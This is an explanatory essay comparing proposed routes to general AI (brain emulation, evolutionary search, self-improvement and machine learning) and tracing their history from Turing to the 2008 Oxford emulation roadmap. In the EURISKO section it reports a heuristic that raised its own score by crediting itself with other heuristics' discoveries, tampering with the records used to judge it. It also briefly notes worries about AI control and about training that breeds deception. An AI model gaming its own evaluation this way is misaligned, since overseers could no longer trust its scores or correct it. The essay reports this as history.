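# Routes to general AI: brain emulation, evolutionary search, self-improvement, and why scaled deep learning with human feedback took the lead

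## Three proposed routes to general AI

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a computer system about as capable as a person across most intellectual tasks. Researchers have hoped to build one since the 1950s, but for most of that time nobody knew which method would work, so people who took the prospect seriously listed candidate methods. The leading systems of the 2020s are large neural networks that learn from human writing and then from human judgements of their output. They are hard to place in most of these lists, partly because the people who wrote them already disagreed about how to classify learning.

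One of the most widely read lists of routes to general AI is in Tim Urban's *The AI Revolution* (2015), an essay for his blog Wait But Why that Gizmodo later republished. Urban named the three strategies he had come across most often: copying the brain, rerunning evolution, and having the computer improve itself.

Copying the brain could mean borrowing ideas from neuroscience, and Urban's example was the artificial neural network. A more ambitious version is whole brain emulation, which means running a model of a scanned brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the procedure in The Conversation in September 2014. Technicians would freeze or vitrify a brain, slice it thinly and scan the slices with an array of microscopes. Software would trace the neurons and their connections (a map called a connectome), add a model of how each type of neuron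 behaves, and run the result on a very large computer. Bostrom thought this would take very sophisticated technology but no deep new theory.

Evolutionary search uses a genetic algorithm. A population of programs attempts some tasks, the best performers are combined by merging half of each parent's code, the worst are removed, and the cycle repeats many times without human help. Natural evolution took about a billion years, but Urban saw three ways to speed up the process. Engineers can favour helpful changes instead of relying on random mutation, select for intelligence, which was never a goal of natural evolution, and skip problems such as how a cell gets its energy, because computers run on electricity. He left open whether these advantages would save enough time.

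Urban's last strategy was to build a computer whose main skills would be doing AI research and rewriting its own code. Other writers use the term seed AI for a modest program like this, meant to reach general intelligence by redesigning itself. It would do so through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes a better one, which then makes a better one in turn. He thought this might be the most promising method.

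### Other people's lists

Five years earlier, in *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) had listed four routes: emulation, artificial evolution, direct programming and machine learning. In direct programming, people write the whole program, perhaps with a database of facts about the world. In machine learning, they write only a starting system and a learning algorithm, and the system learns the rest through exposure to the right environment. Chalmers doubted that direct programming would succeed but did not rule out the other three.

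He left self-improvement out of his four because, in his account, it takes over only once machines have passed the human level, and then carries them far beyond it. He did allow that something much less intelligent than a person might start the process, provided it could design a system better than itself. But the clearest example he could find of a designer with that ability was the human species.

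Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) covers a more distant goal than general AI, any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain, so some of its paths don't require general AI. Katja Grace's chapter summary for an online discussion group, *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), lists the book's five paths: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. Simulated evolution, brain-inspired design and seed AI all fall under the first. Bostrom's article for The Conversation gives a different list: brain-inspired or "neuromorphic" AI, mathematics from first principles, brute computing force with heavy use of genetic algorithms, emulation, and making humans cleverer first.

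*AI-GAs*, by the computer scientist Jeff Clune (2019), also describes three routes, but they differ from Urban's. One is the "manual path", which he thought nearly everyone in machine learning was already following. Researchers first discover the building blocks of intelligence one paper at a time (memory modules, attention mechanisms, better ways to set a network's starting values), and later some group has to assemble them into a working mind. Clune expected the assembly to be very difficult. The parts interact in ways that are hard to predict, the boldest attempts so far had combined about six to thirteen of them, and general AI might need dozens or hundreds. He compared the job to the Apollo programme, but pointed out that academic science rewards small teams who publish often.

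Clune preferred an AI-generating algorithm, which would learn almost everything that people now design by hand. One part searches for the network's structure, another searches for the rule by which the network learns, and a third invents the environments in which it learns. He considered the third part the hardest and least studied. His group's POET algorithm is a small example of it. POET starts with a simulated robot on an easy obstacle course. When the robot does well enough, POET copies the course with slight changes, keeps the new version only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current robots, and moves the best available robot onto it. The courses get harder as the robots get more capable, and sometimes a better robot that learned its skills on another course replaces one that is stuck.

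This closely resembles evolution, and Clune took Darwinian evolution as proof that the idea can work. He still rejected the label "evolutionary". He argued that other search methods could run the outer loop just as well, and he worried that machine-learning researchers had dismissed evolutionary methods and would dismiss his proposal by association. He thought the AI-generating path was somewhat more likely than the manual one to succeed first, but he was highly uncertain. He gave one paragraph late in the paper to the "mimic path", his name for rebuilding animal brains in faithful detail. A faithful copy cannot use any of the shortcuts that abstraction offers, and the tools for observing activity inside a living brain are hard to build.

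The lists sort routes by different criteria. "Copy the brain" describes where a design comes from, "rerun evolution" describes a way of searching for one, and "let the computer do it" describes who does the searching. A single project could combine all three, for example a program that improves itself by evolving variants of a brain-inspired network. Clune expected such hybrids and admitted that it would often be hard to tell which path a group was on.

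### Chalmers's two arguments

Why think that any of these routes leads anywhere? Chalmers gave two arguments, and they remain the clearest statement of the case. The emulation argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will be able to emulate that machine.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI (by which he means AI at least as intelligent as an average human).

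He concludes that there will be AI before long, meaning within centuries, absent "defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps people from using an ability they have, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention.

Each premise has had well-known opponents. J.R. Lucas argued against the first from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems in mathematics, claiming that people are more sophisticated than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued against the second, claiming that no computer could emulate human thinking. Chalmers replied that engineers need not use an ordinary computer. If brains exploit some exotic quantum process, as Penrose believes, an artificial system could exploit it too. John Searle and Ned Block argued against the third, claiming that an emulation might behave like a person and have no mind. Chalmers defined intelligence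 as behaviour for this argument, since a machine that only acts superintelligent would transform the world just the same. These replies do not rule out the possibility that something non-physical, which nobody can copy, may steer the brain. Chalmers thought the evidence was against this but did not consider the matter settled.

I think most of the practical difficulty sits in the second premise.

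Chalmers argues that brain emulation is possible in principle because we can simulate physical processes as closely as we like. His argument leaves open how much detail an emulation needs, and whether anyone could collect that detail or afford to run the emulation. Grace notes that the physicist Richard Jones considers emulation infeasible because he expects it to require simulating the brain at the level of molecules. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper in the computing journal *Informatica*, takes the middle position that emulation is unlikely without nanometre-scale probes, because much of the brain's information processing happens in structures smaller than a cell.

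The evolutionary argument is shorter:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution did that, then we can produce AI before long.

Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, ought to be able to produce it much faster. A critic can reply that evolution needed an immense history that nobody could reproduce, or a lot of luck. Chalmers responds by adding the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, which are that evolution produced human intelligence and that if evolution could do so, people can too. This makes the second premise easier to accept, but anyone who believes in the luck will now reject the first, so the objection still stands.

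We can't easily rule out such luck by observing that intelligence evolved on Earth. If evolution produced intelligent life on only one planet in a trillion, the inhabitants of that planet would still find that it had succeeded, because nobody on the other planets would exist to notice the failures. According to Grace, Bostrom warns in his book against inferring from our own existence that evolution is likely to produce intelligence, though she adds that philosophers dispute whether this inference is a mistake.

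Neither argument establishes which method will produce general AI first, as Chalmers acknowledges. He does distinguish the routes by whether they are "extendible", meaning that people can easily improve the method to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction already creates human-level intelligence, but it is not obviously extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Emulation is not obviously extendible either, because once a copy of a brain is accurate, a more accurate copy is no smarter. Emulated people might still help by running on faster hardware, working in large clusters, or teaching us how thinking works, but the extra intelligence would have to come from some other method. Machine learning and artificial evolution look extendible, because engineers can improve the algorithm and run it for longer.

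In a talk reported by The New Atlantis, Chalmers went further and called simulated evolution the most plausible way to a self-amplifying intelligence. The blog Rationally Speaking (2009) complained that he had conflated natural selection, artificial selection, physical evolution and virtual evolution. That complaint has some force. Natural selection favors whatever survives and reproduces, while a breeder selects for a trait on purpose, so evidence that natural selection can produce a mind is not yet evidence that artificial selection can.

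Clune's paper describes a problem with Urban's hope of selecting directly for intelligence. In an example Clune takes from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, a breeder starts with bacteria and breeds from those with the best scores on an IQ test. Every bacterium scores zero, so the test can't guide selection until something about as clever as a child has already evolved. Selecting by score can also favor changes that lead to a dead end. Clune proposed dropping the target and continually generating varied challenges, expecting that general intelligence would eventually emerge as the solution to some of them.

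A weak point of self-improvement is the assumption that each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers identified this as the crucial assumption in the case for an intelligence explosion. If a 10% improvement in one generation yields only 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on, the improvements never stop, but they add up to only about 21%.

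### Where learning belongs

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each one by an adjustable weight, adds up the results, and passes a number on to the next layer. The weights, along with a few other adjustable numbers, are the network's parameters, and they determine what the network does. They are set by training rather than by hand. Urban described training as strengthening the connections behind a right answer and weakening those behind a wrong one, which conveys the general idea but doesn't explain how the computer determines which connections to change, and by how much.

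The usual method is gradient descent, which computes how each parameter affects the error and moves every parameter slightly to reduce it. A toy network might have one parameter, *w*, that multiplies its input. Suppose the input is 2, the right answer is 6, and *w* starts at 1. The network outputs 2, which is off by 4, so the squared error is 16. The slope of the squared error with respect to *w* is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. The slope is negative, so raising *w* slightly lowers the error. If the step size is 0.01 times the slope, *w* rises to 1.16 and the squared error falls to about 13.5. After enough repetitions, *w* settles at 3. Real networks do the same with millions or billions of parameters, using backpropagation to compute all the slopes in one backward pass through the layers.

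An evolutionary search could train the same network by changing the parameters at random and keeping the changes that helped. This works well enough with one parameter, but with a billion, each trial measures only the combined effect of many random changes, while backpropagation calculates which way to adjust every parameter. A commenter under Grace's summary pointed this out in 2014 and suggested that backpropagation could be faster by a factor as large as the number of parameters.

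Gradient descent works by reducing an error, which can be defined in several ways. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage in making a language model, the network reads a passage and predicts what comes next. The text already contains the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. In reinforcement learning, the system tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. This is useful when people can judge a result but cannot specify the correct action in advance.

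Engineers measure computation in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as a multiplication or addition, so a unit with a thousand inputs takes roughly two thousand FLOP each time it runs. The total computation for a training run is given in FLOP, and a computer's speed in FLOP per second.

Urban classed artificial neural networks as a way of copying the brain. Luke Muehlhauser (2015) disagreed in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*. Muehlhauser, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the safety of advanced AI, liked Urban's essay overall but corrected some details. He wrote that artificial neural networks go back to the 1940s and mimic the brain "only in the most basic sense". He offered temporal-difference learning as a more specific parallel. In this form of reinforcement learning, a system keeps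 adjusting its prediction of future reward as later predictions come in. But computer scientists were using the algorithm before anyone discovered that the brain uses it too, so they had not copied it from biology.

Muehlhauser also rejected Urban's claim that most models of the way to general AI rely on self-improvement. He expected self-improvement to matter mostly after general AI. He thought that getting there would be "mostly about human engineering work", probably until shortly before the leading project succeeded, and that almost nobody in 2015 was working directly on recursive self-improvement because it was too far beyond anyone's abilities. He replied "No we haven't" to Urban's report that scientists had recently emulated the 302 neurons of a flatworm.

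Muehlhauser seems right on the narrow point about neural networks. Gradient descent on layers of simple units requires no brain scan and very little neuroscience. But his "human engineering" is a loose category too, since it covers both a programmer who writes every rule and one who writes a short learning algorithm and feeds it a lot of data. Chalmers had distinguished these as direct programming and machine learning, and expected only the second to have much chance of success.

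Clune, by contrast, put ordinary deep learning, meaning the training of neural networks with many layers, on the manual path, because people still chose the network's structure, its learning algorithm and its training environment. But he thought the history of the field favoured learning over design. In computer vision, programmers first tried to write the whole system by hand. Then they designed features such as edge detectors and let an algorithm learn how to combine them. From around 2012 they had enough data and computing power for an algorithm to learn the entire system, and this worked better. Clune expected that the parts people still chose would come to be learned too.

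A large network that learns from text therefore counts as brain-copying for Urban, human engineering for Muehlhauser, machine learning for Chalmers and the manual path for Clune. How well these predictions score depends heavily on which classification is used.

### What each route would look like

The routes also differ in what progress would look like. The table adds a fourth route, engineering with machine learning, to Urban's three. Few of the writers listed milestones, so several entries under "signs of progress" are inferences from how the route is supposed to work.

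| Route | Main obstacle | Signs of progress | Kind of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain emulation | Scanning in enough detail, and knowing enough neuroscience to turn the scans into a working model | Working emulations of larger and larger nervous systems, from worm to insect to mouse | Humanlike, perhaps with one person's memories; a crude version might be a distorted human |
| Evolutionary search | Enough computation, and a form of selection that actually leads towards intelligence | Evolved systems that master a widening range of tasks, possibly followed by a sudden jump | Potentially very alien, with habits that paid off in its simulated world |
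| Seed AI | Writing a first program that can improve its own design | Improvements that make further improvements easier | Probably unlike a human; much depends on whether its original goals survive the rewriting |
| Engineering with machine learning | Finding the right algorithms and training environment, and getting many parts to work together | Learned systems that replace hand-built ones and cover more tasks | Alien unless the designers deliberately make it humanlike |

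Some of these signs would be hard to interpret. Urban expected emulation to advance gradually through the animal kingdom, but Grace, in a comment under her own summary, thought it an unusually good candidate for an abrupt jump, because a successful copy would reproduce a finished technology that nobody had designed step by step. Muehlhauser warned that signs could also mislead by suggesting progress where there was none. Many methods that do well on a narrow task later turn out to be dead ends, so successes in chess or translation need not be progress towards general AI.

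Grace suggested in the same discussion that programmers using evolutionary search should at least know roughly how intelligent their current systems are, if they select them by testing their intelligence. Someone replied that the test might be too imprecise to detect the crucial moment. Clune shared the worry. He expected plenty of visible progress first, but thought it possible that combining the right ingredients with enough computation would one day produce a large, unexpected jump.

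These writers cared about the kind of mind mainly because of safety. In *The Conversation*, Bostrom preferred the mathematical route because it would force programmers to understand what they were building, whereas brain-inspired design and brute force could succeed without much understanding. He also thought emulation research would probably lead to brain-inspired AI before anyone produced even a distorted copy of a person. *The Technological Landscape* also ranks emulation as safer than brain-inspired AI, which would be messier and would not automatically have human safeguards such as compassion. It argues that nanoscale probes could improve safety by favouring emulation.

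Clune worried that a simulated world that runs on ruthless competition could produce an AI with a talent for violence and deception, even if its designers didn't intend this. He also mentioned that designers could make the AI less foreign to us by giving the program that generates its training environments access to the internet. The program could then base tasks on real images, videos of people doing things, and textbook problems. The resulting AI might be better at solving problems in our world and at understanding us.

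## 1950 to 1990: the first programs that evolved, rewrote themselves or learned

The earliest well-known proposal for a learning machine combined education with evolution. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) estimated how long it would take to write by hand a program that could pass for a person in typed conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people would need fifty years, provided they discarded none of their work. He suggested simulating a child's mind instead and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with so little mechanism that programmers could easily write something similar.

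Turing did not expect anyone to get this "child machine" right at the first attempt. An experimenter would have to build one, see how well it learned, and try another. He compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to the structure as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who traces a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that would fix it. Urban made much the same argument 65 years later.

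Turing considered educating the machine with rewards and punishments, an early version of reinforcement learning. He taught one machine a few things this way, but by methods too unorthodox for him to call the experiment a success. He also noted that if the teacher has no other way of communicating, the amount of information the pupil receives can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before getting it right. Turing therefore wanted another way to communicate with the machine, such as a symbolic language for giving orders.

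### The credit assignment problem

Marvin Minsky, one of the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that set up AI as a field, used the term "credit assignment problem" for the difficulty of working out which parts of a system caused a success or failure. A chess program might make a million internal decisions in a game and then receive one result. Giving each decision a millionth of the credit works only if the decisions contribute more or less independently, which they rarely do in hard problems. Minsky proposed breaking a problem into subgoals and judging each one separately.

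Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which he described in 1959 while at IBM, shows how much a better learning signal helps. The program scored a position by adding up features such as mobility and control of the centre, each with its own weight. It then looked several moves ahead, scored the positions it could reach, and used those scores to calculate a second score for the current position. If the two scores differed, it adjusted the weights. This let it learn at every move instead of once a game. Minsky credited it with matching average human players.

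### Evolving programs

In January 1958, The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* reported on experiments that Richard Friedberg, a second-year medical student, had run at IBM the previous summer. He used an IBM 704 to simulate a very simple computer called Herman, along with a "teacher" and a "learner". The learner filled Herman's memory with a random program of 64 instructions. Herman ran the program on a small task, such as taking two bits and returning 1 only if both were 1, and the teacher checked the answer. Each success made the instructions in that program more likely to appear again in the same places.

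Herman solved some extremely simple problems, but the first success could take several hundred thousand failures. Minsky calculated that this was about a thousand times longer than trying programs at random would take. Friedberg told the newspaper that he was not satisfied with how the successes came about. He compared his progress to that of the first man who noticed that paper sticks to a comb, who was still a long way from inventing radio.

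The scoring system credited the wrong instructions. An instruction that stores a result is useful only if earlier instructions computed the right result, so it has no fixed value. Changing one instruction at a time also made most changes too small to matter, because a nearly correct program usually fails as completely as a nonsensical one.

The follow-up, *A Learning Machine* (Friedberg, Dunham and North, 1959), compared machines with and without the scoring and concluded that grading individual instructions could help. Minsky disagreed. Even with the changes and some useful instructions supplied at the start, the machine still did slightly worse than chance, and he thought the changes had helped only by making the search more random. Both could be right about the numbers, since scoring might improve this machine without making it better than plain random search.

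Splitting a problem into parts and solving the easier ones first worked much better. If one task takes 300,000 random tries, two such tasks that have to succeed together take about 300,000 × 300,000, or 90 billion. Solved one after the other, they take 600,000. But somebody has to know where to split the problem. The scoring also contributed nothing to the success in these experiments.

Several researchers developed evolutionary methods in the 1960s. Altenberg (2016), in *Evolutionary Computation*, credits Fogel with evolving simple state machines in 1964, and Rechenberg and Schwefel with evolving lists of real numbers by adding small random changes. John Holland's genetic algorithm of 1975 added recombination, the merging of two parents that Urban described. In its usual form it works like this:

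1. Write each candidate solution as a string of bits, and start with a random population of strings.
2. Test every candidate and give it a score.
3. Pick parents at random, with better odds for higher scores.
4. Cut two parents at the same point and swap their tails. If 110010 and 001111 are cut in the middle, they produce 110111 and 001010.
5. Flip an occasional bit, replace the old population with the new strings, and go back to step 2.

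Swapping tails keeps neighbouring bits together, so a group that works well can spread intact. Holland showed that if the strings containing a certain short pattern score 20% above the population's average, the next generation will on average contain about 20% more copies of that pattern, minus the copies that cuts and mutations destroy. The algorithm never has to score the pattern itself. This assigns credit more sensibly than Friedberg's method did, but it depends on finding an encoding in which useful bits sit close together and remain useful when combined with different bits. Holland's result doesn't guarantee that such an encoding exists for a given problem.

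### Good's argument and Lenat's programs

The best-known early argument for self-improvement came from I.J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. In a 1965 paper, he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

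Good expected a very large parallel machine, probably built partly as an artificial neural network, rather than a small program rewriting its own code. He suggested that the machine's units might communicate by tiny radio transmitters. He thought its designers would first need to understand more about the human brain or human thought. His argument therefore starts with a machine that is already better than the best human designers, after the hardest part has been done.

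Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, quotes John von Neumann's view that there is a critical level of complexity below which machines can build only simpler machines, and above which each can build something more complex than itself. Turing had similarly compared minds to an atomic pile. He said that most human minds, given an idea, produce less than one idea in reply, but a few produce a whole theory, and he asked whether a machine could be made to do that. Neither man could say how complex such a machine would have to be.

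Douglas Lenat's AM, completed in 1976, seemed at first to have reached that point in mathematics. It began with elementary concepts such as sets and lists, and many heuristics, or rules of thumb, for inventing new concepts and judging whether they were interesting. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, traced how it got to arithmetic. AM loosened its test for whether two lists were equal into a test for whether they were the same size. It then used a heuristic to find a standard form that would make lists of the same size equal. This form replaced every element with the same symbol, so a list of five things became five identical marks. Lenat named these lists "Numbers".

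AM then defined addition and multiplication. It found that some numbers have exactly two divisors and made them a separate concept, the prime numbers. When it restricted addition to primes, the sums seemed to include the even numbers, which led it to Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

AM then stopped producing good ideas. Haase attributed this to heuristics that could not be applied to their own output. The heuristic that produced numbers recognised only a few fixed ways to alter a list, and its result had no internal structure that it could alter again, so AM used it exactly once. Lenat had also supplied some of the meaning, since AM had a special class of lists and a person had to recognise that they stood for numbers.

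In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown argued instead that AM couldn't discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. It was doing number theory with rules written for sets. The obvious fix was to have the program explore heuristics as it would any other subject, and Lenat built his next program, EURISKO, on this idea.

EURISKO stored each heuristic in the same format as its other concepts, with separate entries for when to apply it, what to do and how valuable it had proved. This let one heuristic edit another. For example, one heuristic looked for operations that had produced a few good results but bad ones more than four times out of five, and proposed narrower versions of them. Heuristics counted as operations, so this one could apply to other heuristics and even to itself.

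The program's most famous success came in a tournament for the science-fiction game *Traveller*, where players designed a fleet of warships within a fixed budget. EURISKO tested designs in simulated battles, and Lenat reviewed the results and removed what seemed unpromising. Most entrants in 1981 built fast, balanced fleets. EURISKO's entry had many slow, heavily armoured ships with small weapons, and it won. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone. The game suited the method unusually well because simulated battles showed quickly and fairly clearly how good a design was.

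Heuristics were much harder to judge. EURISKO gave a heuristic a higher value if it had helped to make valuable discoveries, and one new heuristic soon had almost the highest value possible. Lenat eventually found that whenever another heuristic made a promising discovery, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. Heuristics could modify any part of the program, including any safeguard he wrote, so he eventually added a small section of code that they couldn't change. This was a new form of the credit assignment problem, because the system could now change the records used to judge it.

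Lenat and Brown also concluded that AM's early success owed a lot to its programming language, Lisp. Many basic mathematical ideas take only a line or two of Lisp, so a small random change to one often gives another meaningful idea. Heuristics took much more code, and a random change usually broke them. EURISKO's format helped by dividing heuristics into small meaningful pieces, but people had to design that format, and a new subject might need a different one. Lenat and Brown wrote that learning heuristics was much harder than they had first realised, and reported only "some successes".

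The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success in its behaviour but a methodological failure, because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its results. That seems harsh on Lenat, who did try to explain AM's problems. Haase considered this unusual in a field where researchers normally dropped a program after a few impressive examples. Neither program shows the runaway process that Good described. Yampolskiy reserves the term recursive self-improvement for systems that improve their own ability to improve, and in 2015 he knew of no working example. Jürgen Schmidhuber had at least tried to build one. According to Yampolskiy's *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software*, Schmidhuber's 1987 diploma thesis applied an evolutionary method to itself, so that it could evolve better ways of evolving programs.

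### The perceptron controversy

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, introduced the perceptron in the late 1950s. In the hardware version he built, 400 light sensors fed a layer of units through fixed, largely random connections. These units fed the outputs through adjustable weights, and an output switched on if its weighted total passed a threshold. The machine changed the weights only after a wrong answer. If an output stayed off when it should have been on, the machine raised the weights from the active units, and if an output came on when it should have stayed off, the machine lowered them.

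If any setting of the weights classifies all the training examples correctly, this rule is guaranteed to find such a setting after a finite number of corrections. This works because only one layer learns. Every adjustable weight acts directly on an output, so it is easy to tell which way to move it.

Some tasks, however, have no correct setting, so no amount of training can teach them. Suppose an output should switch on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights *u* and *v* and the threshold *t*. The output must stay off when both inputs are off, so *t* is at least 0. Each input must be enough by itself, so *u* and *v* are each greater than *t*. But then *u* + *v* is greater than 2*t*, and therefore greater than *t*, so the output also switches on when both inputs are on.

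Minsky and Seymour Papert generalised such results in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). They proved, for example, that a perceptron can detect whether the number of active inputs is odd only if at least one of its intermediate units is connected to every input. An extra layer of suitable units solves the two-input problem, but nobody had a good general rule for training that layer. In *A Pattern Recognition Program that Generates, Evaluates, and Adjusts its Own Operators*, Uhr and Vossler had tried generating feature detectors at random and keeping the useful ones, though they expected their program to fail on patterns very different from those it had learned from. Minsky and Papert suspected that extending the perceptron to more layers would be "sterile", but they had no proof and presented this as an intuition for others to test.

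A 1996 study by the sociologist Mikel Olazaran, which drew on interviews with people from both sides, found that neural-network researchers already knew about many of the limits described in the book. It also found that several groups had begun to move to other work before 1969 because they could not train multilayer networks. Some neural-network research continued throughout, although the usual story is that the book proved the networks to be a dead end and researchers abandoned them. Olazaran argued that people came to read the book as a final refutation partly because symbolic AI, which represents knowledge in explicit statements and rules, was by then winning the funding and institutional support.

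Minsky and his colleagues did have a rival programme to promote. *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, a commentary on one of Minsky's early papers, describes how the Dartmouth meeting helped to separate AI from neighbouring fields. MIT's *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* stated the laboratory's "core viewpoint", that thinking depends on symbolic descriptions. Even on Olazaran's account, though, the field had no training method that worked well in 1969. Better funding might have produced one sooner.

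### Backpropagation

In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method for computing the slopes that gradient descent needs. Others had worked out the mathematics earlier, including Paul Werbos in his 1974 thesis. A network with two weights is enough to show how the method works.

Suppose a hidden unit multiplies the input by *a*, and an output unit multiplies the result by *b*. The input is 1, the right answer is 4, and the weights start at *a* = 2 and *b* = 1. The hidden unit gives 2 and so does the output unit, so the squared error is (2 − 4)² = 4. The calculation then runs backwards:

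- The slope of the squared error with respect to the output is 2 × (2 − 4) = −4.
- *b* multiplies the hidden value, 2, so its slope is −4 × 2 = −8.
- *a* affects the output only through *b*, so its slope is −4 × *b* × the input, or −4 × 1 × 1 = −4.

With a step size of 0.05, *b* rises by 0.4 to 1.4 and *a* rises by 0.2 to 2.2. The output becomes 3.08, and the squared error falls from 4 to about 0.85. *b* moves twice as far as *a* because it had twice the influence on the output. A larger network repeats the same multiplication through every layer.

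Real hidden units also pass their totals through a smooth curve. Without the curve, the second layer would add nothing, because multiplying by *a* and then by *b* is the same as multiplying once by *ab*. The curve has to be smooth so that there is a slope to pass back. Rosenblatt's on-off switches are flat on both sides of the threshold, so a small change in a weight usually has no effect on the output.

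In one demonstration, Rumelhart and two colleagues trained a network to detect whether a row of six bits was symmetrical. A single bit gives no evidence of symmetry, so the network needed hidden units that compared bits, and training produced them without anyone designing them. The researchers warned that gradient descent could get stuck at a setting that no small change would improve, and they did not consider the procedure, as it stood, a plausible model of how brains learn.

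Backpropagation also needs a correct answer to compare with the output. Around 1990 *The Genesys System*, a paper on simulated evolution, gave this as a reason to train neural networks with genetic algorithms, which need only a score for overall performance. Its simulated animals had to follow a winding trail with gaps, and they started with random programs or networks. The paper reports that after 100 to 200 generations, a large fraction of the population followed the trail almost perfectly. The experiments typically used a population of about 64,000, on a computer with 16,000 processors.

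## 1988 to 2013: the plan to copy the human brain

By 1990, nobody could say how far evolved programs, self-modifying programs or neural networks were from general AI. Whole brain emulation seemed to avoid this problem. Brains already work, so engineers would only have to copy one, and better microscopes and faster computers would bring them measurably closer to doing so.

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared copying a brain to porting a program to a new computer. A programmer who knows a program's language can translate it without understanding what the program does. Likewise, engineers might learn how neurons, or the synapses that pass signals between them, respond to inputs, record how these parts connect in one person's brain, and run the resulting model on a computer. Hanson thought a good enough model of each part must exist, because physics is local and brains keep working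 despite small disturbances, but admitted it might be hard to find.

He gave no date. After nine years in AI research, he suspected that designing a mind from scratch was one of the hardest tasks people could attempt. Computers might therefore match the brain's power long before anyone knew how to program them with human intelligence, in which case copying the brain would come first. He also expected the first success to attract a lot of money, because investors could duplicate a skilled worker as easily as any other software.

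The roboticist Hans Moravec had already popularised the idea in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In one scene, summarised in *Pattern Identity*, a robot surgeon rests a hand full of instruments on a patient's exposed brain and scans the top few millimetres. The surgeon replaces that layer with a software model and works down until the whole mind is running on a computer. Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to match the brain's computing power by 2010 and a personal computer to do so by 2030.

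These forecasts were about hardware, and Moravec didn't expect the software to come from copying the brain. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he called the direct imitation of nervous systems "very slow", partly because examining a working brain is so tedious, and he expected faster progress from robotics. He repeated this view in *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (1995) and predicted that a personal computer would match human intelligence in less than fifty years.

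In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the brain around 2020, that a machine would pass for a person in conversation by 2029, and that individual people would be uploaded by the end of the 2030s. He extrapolated these dates from exponential trends in computing and brain scanning. He expected scientists to work out how each brain region processes information and then build AI on the same principles. He thought such an AI would need about 10¹⁶ calculations a second, while uploading a particular person might take a thousand times more.

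### The Oxford roadmap

The most detailed plan came from a 2007 workshop of specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Sandberg and Bostrom turned the discussion into a roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). They thought emulation had a clear goal that existing technology could reach if it kept improving, whereas AI research had no good measure of how far it had to go.

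Sandberg and Bostrom's plan assumes what they called scale separation, meaning that below some level of detail, a simple summary can replace the details without changing the larger behaviour. A programmer can reproduce what a computer chip does by tracking its bits and ignoring its electrons, but a turbulent fluid can't be simplified this way because its small eddies affect the large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that emulation would fail if brains were more like turbulent fluids.

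Scanning would destroy the brain. Technicians would cut it into slices 50 nanometres thick and image them with electron microscopes at a resolution of 5 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide. Scanning a whole human brain would produce about 1.4 × 10²¹ voxels, or three-dimensional pixels.

Microscopes could already resolve this much detail in 2008, but they were far too slow. One type, which images the face of a block of tissue and then shaves off a layer, would have taken about 2,000 years to image 10 cubic millimetres. Sandberg and Bostrom sketched a faster arrangement in which a thousand slicing machines, each ten times faster than the existing prototype, would cut up the brain in 3.5 years. A thousand microscopes with a thousand beams each could then image it in under four years, provided that only a tenth of the tissue needed full resolution.

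Software would then have to translate the images into a model. It would line up the slices, repair gaps, follow each neuron's branches from one slice to the next and find the synapses. People still did most of the tracing by hand, at one to two hours per cubic micrometre. A human brain contains about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ cubic micrometres, so one person would need at least 160 billion years. Sandberg and Bostrom considered this a solvable problem in image processing. They were much less confident about working out from the images how strongly each synapse acts and how each cell behaves, which they called the hardest and least understood part of translation.

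To run the model, a computer would typically divide each neuron into short compartments, treat each compartment as a small electrical circuit, and update all the circuits thousands of times a second. The emulation would also need a simulated or robotic body, since people deprived of sensation or movement start to show mental deficits within days. Simulating a body and its surroundings would add little to the computation required.

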